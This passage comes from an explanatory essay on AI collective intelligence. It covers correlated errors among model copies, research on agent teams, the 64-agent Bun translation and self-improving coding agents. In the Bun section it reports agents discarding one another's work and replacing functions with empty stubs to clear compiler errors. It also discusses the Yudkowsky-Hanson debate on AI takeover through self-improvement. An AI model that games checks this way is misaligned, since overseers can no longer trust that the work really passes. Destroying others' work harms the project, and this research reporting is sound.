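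World output is also a flawed measure of collective intelligence. In Roodman's figures, it grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019. Much of that growth came from having more people, since the population grew about 1,900-fold and output per person only about 24-fold. An intelligence explosion also requires faster than exponential growth, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The doubling time of world output did shrink over the long run, most clearly in the nineteenth century, but growth since 1990 has been steadier and slower than the earlier trend would predict.

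## What changes when the workers are copies of one AI model?

How an AI model behaves depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which its owner can copy exactly. A company that has trained one model that does research well can therefore run as many copies of it as its computers allow, but it can't copy its best human employee.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people underestimate the consequences of this. In an essay on fully automated firms, whose opening appears in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that the collective advantages of AIs come from being digital, which lets people copy, distil, merge, scale and evolve them, and "have nothing to do with raw IQ". (To distil a model is to train another one, usually cheaper to run, on its outputs.) The claim holds for only some of the losses that human groups suffer.

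### Which losses does copying remove?

Human groups spend a lot of time training newcomers. Yudkowsky's list of civilisation's inefficiencies includes the years of schooling in which each scientist relearns what others already know, which he contrasts with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Copies of an AI model avoid this loss for general skills, because the developer trains the model only once. The delay that Brooks described would shrink but not disappear, because a new copy can already program but still has to learn about the particular project. It can do that quickly and without a teacher by reading the project's code and notes, provided that someone has written the notes.

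Differences in skill also disappear, because every copy is as able as the original. But some human groups benefit from these differences. In Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzle, members could make up for one another's gaps in skill, which copies can't do because they all have the same gaps.

Retiring an AI model need not destroy its skills, because its weights can stay on a disk, whereas the Indian textile plants lost some of their improved practices when managers left. If Planck was right, however, retirement also helps science by removing people who won't give up old ideas. Yudkowsky blames that problem on human stubbornness and ageing brains, which other minds need not share. Current AI agents don't seem much more open-minded. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which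 agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. If every copy starts with the same mistaken belief, there may be no dissenters until someone trains a new model.

Rivalry and shirking probably decrease. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software emulations of human brains, which would be easy to copy. It argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A LessWrong summary by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala says most of these groups' advantage comes from how easy it is to duplicate emulations and preserve those with useful traits. Shulman thought such groups might override human values but might also solve global coordination problems.

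That argument concerns copies of people under selection. Today's AI agents get many of their aims from instructions, so two copies will argue with each other if one is told to defend a plan and the other to attack it. Shared weights make cooperation easier to arrange but don't guarantee it. A copy also has no career to protect and doesn't get tired, but if training has taught the model to cut corners, every copy may do so in the same way.

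Slow communication is a smaller problem for copies of one model than for people. The copies still exchange mostly text, but they read and write it much faster. Their operator can also duplicate an agent in the middle of a task, along with everything it has read and worked out so far. This partly provides a way to copy a state of mind, which Yudkowsky said the World Team lacked.

Combining what the copies find is harder. If a hundred copies each write 20,000 words of analysis, an agent has to read two million words to take in all of it. Summaries of 200 words each would reduce that to 20,000, but they would cut 99% of the text and lose detail, as reports do in a human hierarchy.

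Yudkowsky also lists time as an advantage of AIs. A week has 168 hours, so an AI that never stops works about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Most people are also not scientists, and scientists spend much of their working time on other things. Yudkowsky tests such claims by asking why humans don't have each supposed advantage too, a rule he credits to Hanson. Most humans can't do research because somebody has to grow the food, and AIs would have to pay for their electricity. Yudkowsky replies that a dull job occupies a whole human brain, whereas an AI could do it with a little computing power. But if many AIs competed for such jobs, the pay would fall, so his reply works best if one AI is far ahead of the rest.

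### What one copy learns, the others don't

Running a model does not normally change its weights, so what an agent learns during a task stays in its context. The context is the text the agent is currently working with, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own notes. A thousand copies may start the day with identical skills, but by evening each has information in its context that the others lack.

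Suppose one of 1,000 copies spends an hour discovering that a piece of software gives wrong answers for negative numbers. Each of the other 999 will spend an hour making the same discovery unless the first writes it down where they will look. Alternatively, the developer can train the lesson into the weights and distribute a new version. Training can reach every copy, but it takes longer than leaving a note and can spread a mistake just as widely.

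A context also has a limited length, so a long project needs another form of memory. Bisht and colleagues describe a system that used a shared written record, which its developers credit with keeping the work coherent over 200 agent runs. They add that such a record doesn't by itself make agents track how certain they are or reconsider conclusions that depended on one since refuted. Copies therefore still need good record-keeping, as human organisations do.

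### How many independent opinions do copies provide?

Copies with the same skills tend to have the same blind spots, which matters most when a group pools its judgements. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so it can't remove an error that everyone makes.

Suppose $n$ judges estimate how long a project will take. Each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Each error then has a part that all the judges share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part of the judge's own, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging divides only the second part by $n$, so the variance of the average is

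$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

For independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that this never exceeds $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than two. If $\rho$ is 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3, a hundred are worth 9.2, and the limit is ten. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the comparison of variances is exact only when all the judges' errors vary equally.

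Researchers have mostly measured $\rho$ between different models, which should be less alike than copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and their majority vote was not clearly more accurate than the best single model on any of the three datasets. When all nine models agreed on a question in the main dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

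Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions. This comparison somewhat favours people, because human votes also defined the correct answers.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found similarly correlated errors among 21 judge set-ups, at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A new prompt therefore added less to the panel than a new model family did. In this case, though, the panel beat every individual judge.

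*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they forecast 568 events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The models are old, and the measure exaggerates how much their mistakes overlap. It counts a forecast of 70% as an error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. If an event's true chance were 70%, two perfect forecasters would both say 70%, and their "errors" would match exactly.

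| Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6–3.0 |
| Ten people (Kohli) | about 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 | about 6–12 |
| 21 set-ups (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Three models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because plausible wrong answers attract people too. The more important finding is that accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If this trend continues, checking one model with another will help less as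 models improve.

These limits apply to judgements, so they don't mean that a thousand copies can do only the work of two. Copies that write different parts of a program have no errors to average out. If a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, one correct copy is enough. But extra copies trying the same problem help only if their attempts differ, as Lorge and Solomon's formula assumes when it turns a 30% chance of success for one solver into 76% for four. If a model always solves the same 30% of problems and never any others, four copies still solve 30%.

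### Do AI models have the same ideas?

Research also needs new ideas, and the models resemble one another here too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

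Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will seem more alike than answers to unrelated questions. They found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A smaller effect remains, since pairs of answers from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

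*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added a human comparison, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that several people had already answered. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. The models' answers were four times as long as the people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and a group of people. Models therefore seem less varied than people, but the difference is smaller than the first study suggested.

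The evidence is thinner for scientific ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models recent papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend them. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones by a standard measure of variety, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The study did not include a human comparison, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also repeat one another.

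Variety can also shrink as work goes on. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent repeatedly edited the code for training or prompting a small model, keeping any change that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of change it tried fell by 50% to 70%, though this was hard to see from the code alone because the agent kept editing different lines. By round 300, its gains on the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as its gains on separate tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem with ideas, since a thousand proposals may each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

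### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly, has done little to solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In Kohli's panel, a higher temperature left the correlation between errors unchanged, and in the experiments of He and colleagues it barely slowed the narrowing.

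Prompts have more effect, at least on the wording. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and measured variety rose sharply. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains another technique, which is to ask for several answers with a probability for each and then pick one at random. The model then lists unusual answers that it would otherwise rarely give. Prompting looks less promising for judgements. Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the options with almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

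Keeping track of what the agents have already tried seems to work better. He and colleagues rejected proposals that closely resembled recent ones and favoured neglected kinds of change. Together these measures reduced the loss of variety from 68% to 28%, with almost no loss of speed. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that prompts each agent to consider whether its work differs from that of the others and which assumptions all the agents share. The agent then notes those assumptions privately and tries to challenge at least one by experiment.

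Developers can also change the model. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), directly adjusting a model's weights or internal activity reduced repetition in longer answers by only about 2% to 7%. Training has had a larger effect. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training a small model for originality increased the range of research approaches in its proposals by the equivalent of 1.4 categories out of seven.

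Separately trained models are less alike than copies, but often not by much. Given the correlations in *SynthAVE*, judges from one family are worth at most 1.9 independent judges, however many there are, and judges from different families are worth at most 2.9. Kohli found an even smaller difference between families. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable to human raters pushes them all towards consensus. Separate training also loses some of the benefit of copying, because the developer has to pay to train each model.

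### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best problem-solvers. In their simulation, agents looked for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 random numbers. Each agent had three step lengths and moved whenever one of them led to a higher number. When it got stuck, the next agent continued from there. Ten randomly chosen agents finished about two points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the ten that did best alone. The best agents used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

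Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised in 2014 as close to trivial. The theorem's "best" team consists of the most able agents from a pool so large that it contains many duplicates, so the team ends up as clones of one imperfect agent. The theorem also assumes that for every answer short of the best, some agent can improve on it, and a large enough random team will include all such agents. The clones lose to the random team because they all get stuck on the same answers. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as advice on hiring people, since a firm's employees are not identical. But copies of one AI model working in a laboratory are almost exactly like the theorem's clones, apart from the randomness in each copy's answers.

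Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the simulation's result depends on the numbers being completely random, which makes success on one problem a poor predictor of success on the next. When neighbouring numbers were similar, as in problems where skill carries over, the best agents could outperform the diverse ones.

Hong and Page's agents also always knew which of two answers was better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows what can happen without that knowledge. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so the group had plenty of useful diversity. But its majority vote was right on only 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

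Diversity is therefore most valuable where ideas are easy to check. AI researchers can check many ideas by experiment, but each experiment uses computing power. If ten copies test the same idea, nine of the runs are mostly wasted. That duplication would lower $\lambda$ in Jones's equation, even though copying removes much of the training and some of the communication that lower $\lambda$ for people.

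## Do teams of AI agents work together better than teams of people?

There seems to be no experiment that gives the same jobs to matched teams of people and of AI agents. But researchers have compared teams of agents with the same amount of work done separately, as psychologists did with people. Agent teams can do much better on jobs that divide into parts, but they do worse on jobs whose steps have to happen in order. They usually gain nothing from discussing a question that each member could answer alone.

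Developers mostly arrange agents in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | What passes between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | Several agents try the same task, and a checker or a vote picks an answer | Nothing, since only finished answers go to the checker |
| Debate | Agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own | Answers and the reasons for them |
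| Lead agent with workers | A lead agent divides up the task and combines the results | Instructions to the workers and reports back |
| Peer network | Any agent can message any other, or they all edit the same files | Plans, requests and unfinished work |

The lead agent and its workers are often copies of one model with different instructions.

### Repeated sampling

Having a model attempt a problem many times separately is the AI counterpart of the nominal group, and AI researchers call it repeated sampling. Lorge and Solomon's formula applies to a single problem, and results on a set of problems follow a different pattern because some are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set on 30% of its tries and the other half on only 0.3%. With one try at each problem, it solves 15% of the set on average. With ten tries it solves 50%, with a hundred 63%, and with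 a thousand 98%. Going from ten tries to a hundred adds little because the model solves nearly all the easier problems within ten tries, and a hundred tries still leave most of the harder ones unsolved.

These figures again assume that something can recognise a right answer, such as a proof checker or a good set of tests for a program. Otherwise, the usual method is to take the most common answer. This works even if most tries are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ enough that none is more common than the right one. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong result more likely.

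*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. Agents had to choose among four candidates, but the part of the evidence each agent saw favoured the wrong one. A vote of five agents was right 8% of the time, and a vote of 30 was right 1% of the time.

### Does debate beat a vote?

Agents that debate produce far more text than one agent answering once. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents debating for three rounds used about as many tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write) as 22 separate answers. A fair test therefore has to let the agents working separately use a similar number of tokens.

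*PACE* re-examines nine published studies of agent teams. In data from one of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single run was right 67.0% of the time, five agents debating were right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote of five was right 74.7% of the time. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before reading one another's, so the team would have done better to vote without any discussion. Across the nine studies, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget. That average is probably too pessimistic, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and the sample leaves out the financial tasks on which agent teams have done best.

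A simple model shows how discussion can make a team worse. Suppose that in each round a share $c$ of the wrong agents become right and a share $w$ of the right agents become wrong. If a share $p$ of agents is right to begin with, one round changes it by

$$(1-p)c - pw,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is above $c/(c+w)$. If $c$ is 20% and $w$ is 10%, the threshold is 67%. A team that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round, even though each wrong agent is twice as likely to change its mind as each right one. There are simply more right agents to mislead. The model assumes that $c$ and $w$ don't depend on how many agents are right, which is unrealistic, but the danger it describes is real. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a small model difficult multiple-choice questions, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16% of them, compared with 2% for five separate answers.

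Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument against dividing up a question. An agent can pass on only what it has seen. If a worker summarises a long document and leaves out a date, nobody who reads only the summary can recover it. An agent that had the whole document and made perfect use of it could therefore always do at least as well as a team. In practice, models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up on such texts.

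One study compared a single AI agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving the team and the single agent the same number of reasoning tokens. It reports that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every token budget except the smallest. But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's recount, the teams were less than one percentage point behind on average and did better in 32 of 96 comparisons.

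### Divisible and sequential tasks

A question that one agent can answer in a few minutes is a poor test of teamwork. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks in which agents had to search for information, use tools and react to the results. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone and in four kinds of team. Single agents and teams had the same cap on total reasoning rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The last two columns of the table show how much a team's success rate rose or fell relative to the single agent's.

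| Task | Success rate of one agent | Lead agent with workers | Separate agents, answers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The two extremes arose because the tasks differ in how easily they divide into independent parts. To analyse a merger, one agent can look at regulation and news, another can read the companies' filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, without waiting for each other. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and then craft the wall. The teams turned these three short steps into separate jobs, such as researching the recipe and checking the inventory, and used up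 their budget on messages to each other.

The financial result also shows how much of the gain came from teamwork. Separate agents got about 70% of the improvement with no communication at all, although the program that combined their work only joined the answers together without comparing them. Adding a lead agent produced the rest. On web research, by contrast, separate agents did much worse than one agent, while a peer network did 9% better. (The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.)

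Kim and colleagues' most reliable statistical finding is that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is partly unavoidable, because an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve. If the pattern holds, as models get better, teams will be useful only on tasks harder than today's.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of AI agents failed at tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking the work helps. They estimate that separate agents multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams whose lead agent checked the work. These estimates come from the agents' records and measure the extra work that failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong.

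In a smaller test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best in teams of seven, and a stronger one did best in a smaller team when the agents worked in a peer network. Kim and colleagues also estimate that doubling a team from two agents to four, or from three to six, nearly triples the number of rounds it needs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising with team size, so a team of eight is not necessarily the cheapest or fastest.

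### Why agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues listed 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. They started with 150 records of agent teams at work, in which human experts identified the failures, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). A language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 records from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

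*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of AI agents that made forecasts, both of which also occur in human committees. In one team, an agent gave up a correct minority view after the others criticised it. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

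Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent all these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agent teams to organisations of capable people that fail because of bad structure. The comparison is reasonable, but their evidence comes from models now well over a year old. Better models may at least avoid some of the communication failures.

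In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied those failures in a controlled setting. They asked two agents to add one feature each to the same program. The features were compatible, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Afterwards the researchers merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

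Pairs of the strongest agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Sending messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or arrived too late. Agents also broke promises about what they would change and made wrong assumptions about their partner's plans. Occasionally a pair divided the work sensibly or negotiated a solution, which suggests that developers could train agents to do this more often.

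Agents can also fail to share what only they know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, agents could have identified the right one of four candidates by combining their evidence. But every agent mentioned all its private evidence on only 6% of the problems, and their debates reached the right answer 18% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One copy of the same model with all the evidence was right 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. The model was small and weak, so stronger ones may do much better. People make the same mistake. Since a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, psychologists have repeatedly found that groups spend too much time on information everybody already has.

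### Rewriting Bun with 64 agents

In May 2026 a much larger team of agents completed a real software project, translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring memory errors that Rust is designed to prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation of the whole program in 11 days.

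At peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude ran at once. The job would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic and had early access to the model, so he is not an independent judge. But Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun. This supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use.

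The job was unusually easy to divide. Each of the 1,448 Zig files already specified what its Rust version should do. Sumner spent about three hours working out general translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a shared guide, so the agents didn't have to negotiate them. The translated files did not work together at first, and the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) produced a list of about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these up by package, and later did the same with the failing tests.

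It was also unusually easy to check. Bun's existing tests make over a million checks on some systems, and because they were written in a third language, they worked equally well on the old and new versions. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, so they had a fresh view even though they were copies of the same model.

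Sumner mainly supervised the process and corrected it. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents started running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. He banned those commands and split the agents into four groups with separate copies of the code. Later, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours. The finished translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed by the team, and the new version of Bun fixed 128 older ones.

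This shows that a team can save time, a benefit that comparisons at equal compute leave out. If 64 agents had worked continuously for 11 days, one agent doing the same work at the same speed would have needed almost two years. A team that uses compute inefficiently can still be worth running if it finishes that much sooner. But a translation starts from a finished original, while in research the team also has to work out what to build.

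Genewein and colleagues mention other very large AI jobs of 2026. OpenAI's systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. The systems also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer could check. These jobs are also easy to divide, since work on one flaw or theorem rarely depends on work on another.

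### More agents or a better model?

Someone with a fixed amount of compute can either run more agents or train and run a better model. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question which of these adds more intelligence per unit of compute.

Suppose a small model solves 30% of problems, and a larger one solves 60% but costs four times as much to run. Four independent tries with the small model include a right answer 76% of the time, so the small model is the better buy if a computer can check the answers. If nobody can tell which answer is right and the user has to pick at random, the small model is still right only 30% of the time, so the larger one is better. Extra tries also help less if copies tend to make the same mistakes. But a developer has to pay to train the larger model, which is worthwhile only if people use it enough.

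The developer can also give different models different jobs. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, teams did better with a strong model as the workers than with a strong model as the lead. On that task it was better to use compute for the workers than for the lead, though results from a single kind of task can't establish a general rule.

Genewein and colleagues argue that large groups of agents could eventually behave like a single agent with abilities and aims of its own, as a company does. They also expect such groups to need fewer layers of management than a company, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Experiments so far give some reason for caution about this, since the lead agent still has to read the replies.

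Genewein and colleagues also describe how groups could improve themselves by specialising. If dividing up the work saves resources, the group can use the savings to run more agents, which allows further specialisation. This mattered in human history, when farming freed some people to do other work. But today's agents are mostly generalists with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think most of the gains come from working in parallel. Nobody knows whether real specialists would add much more.

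### Comparing agents with people

Agent teams avoid some large productivity losses that occur in teams of people. Waiting to speak caused most of the loss in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming groups, but any number of agents can write at the same time. Agents can also adopt a new working method much faster than people can. Sumner changed the behaviour of dozens of agents within hours by editing their instructions.

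It is harder to tell whether agents lose more than people as teams grow. Kim and colleagues found that performance peaked at fewer than ten agents, whereas the total output of human software teams keeps rising with size. But the agents shared a fixed budget, so each had less to work with as the team grew. The studies would be comparable only if each new agent added to the budget, as each new employee adds working hours.

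*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that some failures may be more common among agents. *CooperBench* sharply contrasts its agents with human teams, but Khatua and colleagues did not give the tasks to any people. They also chose features whose code would overlap, and a sensible manager would give such features to one programmer.

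Sixty-four agents succeeded on Bun, whereas pairs of agents failed on *CooperBench*. The Bun agents used a newer model, but they also had a detailed guide, constant checks and a human manager who stepped in when they got in one another's way. Without a trial that changes only one of these things, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better agents and how much from better organisation.

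The best evidence on teams of AI agents comes from programming, the kind of work that is easiest to check. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which studied pairs of agents, explains that researchers concentrate on programming because they can test whether the combined work is correct. Open-ended research is the hardest case to study because it often has no such test.

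## What changes when a mind can edit itself?

Sumner improved a team of agents by editing their instructions, as a manager might. But the developer of an AI model can also retrain it, redesign it or run it on faster chips, and no manager can make comparable changes to an employee's brain.

Yudkowsky uses this difference to explain why the human record might be a poor guide to AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he points out that people made all their gains from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms those neurons run. An AI could use its gains to do all three, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than human abilities have. He also argues that better brains need not get exponentially harder to make, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus*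 to modern humans as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this comparison is "incredibly oversimplified".

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 debate. Hanson observes that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in history changed the world economy's growth rate substantially and for long. He asks why anyone should expect an AI to take over the world by improving itself if they wouldn't expect it of a firm like UberTool, his hypothetical company whose tools improve one another. Yudkowsky's answer is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or a change in its own structure. Hanson replies that he isn't sure he understands the term and doesn't see why AIs should build on their gains any better than human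 teams with tools do.

One way to take up Hanson's challenge is to list what an AI system can change about itself and ask what people do instead.

| What changes | Typical delay before the change takes effect | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and surrounding software | Minutes to hours | Notes, tools and working methods |
| Weights, by further training | Seconds for a small edit, days or weeks for a large one | Learning and practice |
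| Training method | A new training run, often months | Better schooling, which takes a generation |
| Architecture (how the model's network is laid out) | A new training run | Redesigning the brain, which nobody can do |
| Chips | A year or more | Faster neurons, which nobody can make |

People have always been able to make the first kind of change, and Engelbart's team made almost no other kind. People can also learn, though slowly. So the argument from fixed brains is strongest for changes to architecture and chips, which are also the changes an AI system has to wait longest for.

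Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much delay matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, the reaction took two minutes to double. If it had reached the same multiplication without needing the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In his fast scenario, an AI similarly avoids delay by making its first gains from rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

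### Rewriting the surrounding software

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The harness is easier to change than the model, so most experiments have started there.

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with one simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, their system chose an agent from an archive. That agent studied records of its own performance on a programming test, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, leaving the underlying model unchanged. The new version then took the test, and joined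 the archive if it could still edit code. The archive kept weak agents as well as strong ones, because a poor version sometimes led to a better one.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, up from 20%. It had learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file. It also made several attempts at each task and picked the best, so some of the gain came from using more compute per task.

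Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The scores below come from the task samples they used during the search, including one from Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

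The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version in which the starting agent made every change, and which was therefore not recursive, gained 19. The 11-point difference suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In support of this, 51% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. The final agent roughly matched the best openly available agent designed by people, but did not match the best proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have improved the agent further.

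Previously, people wrote the part of the system that generated instructions for each improvement, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that part editable too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses the success of an agent's descendants to guide its search. An agent with a modest score but excellent descendants is more useful to a self-improvement loop than a high-scoring agent whose changes lead to no further improvement.

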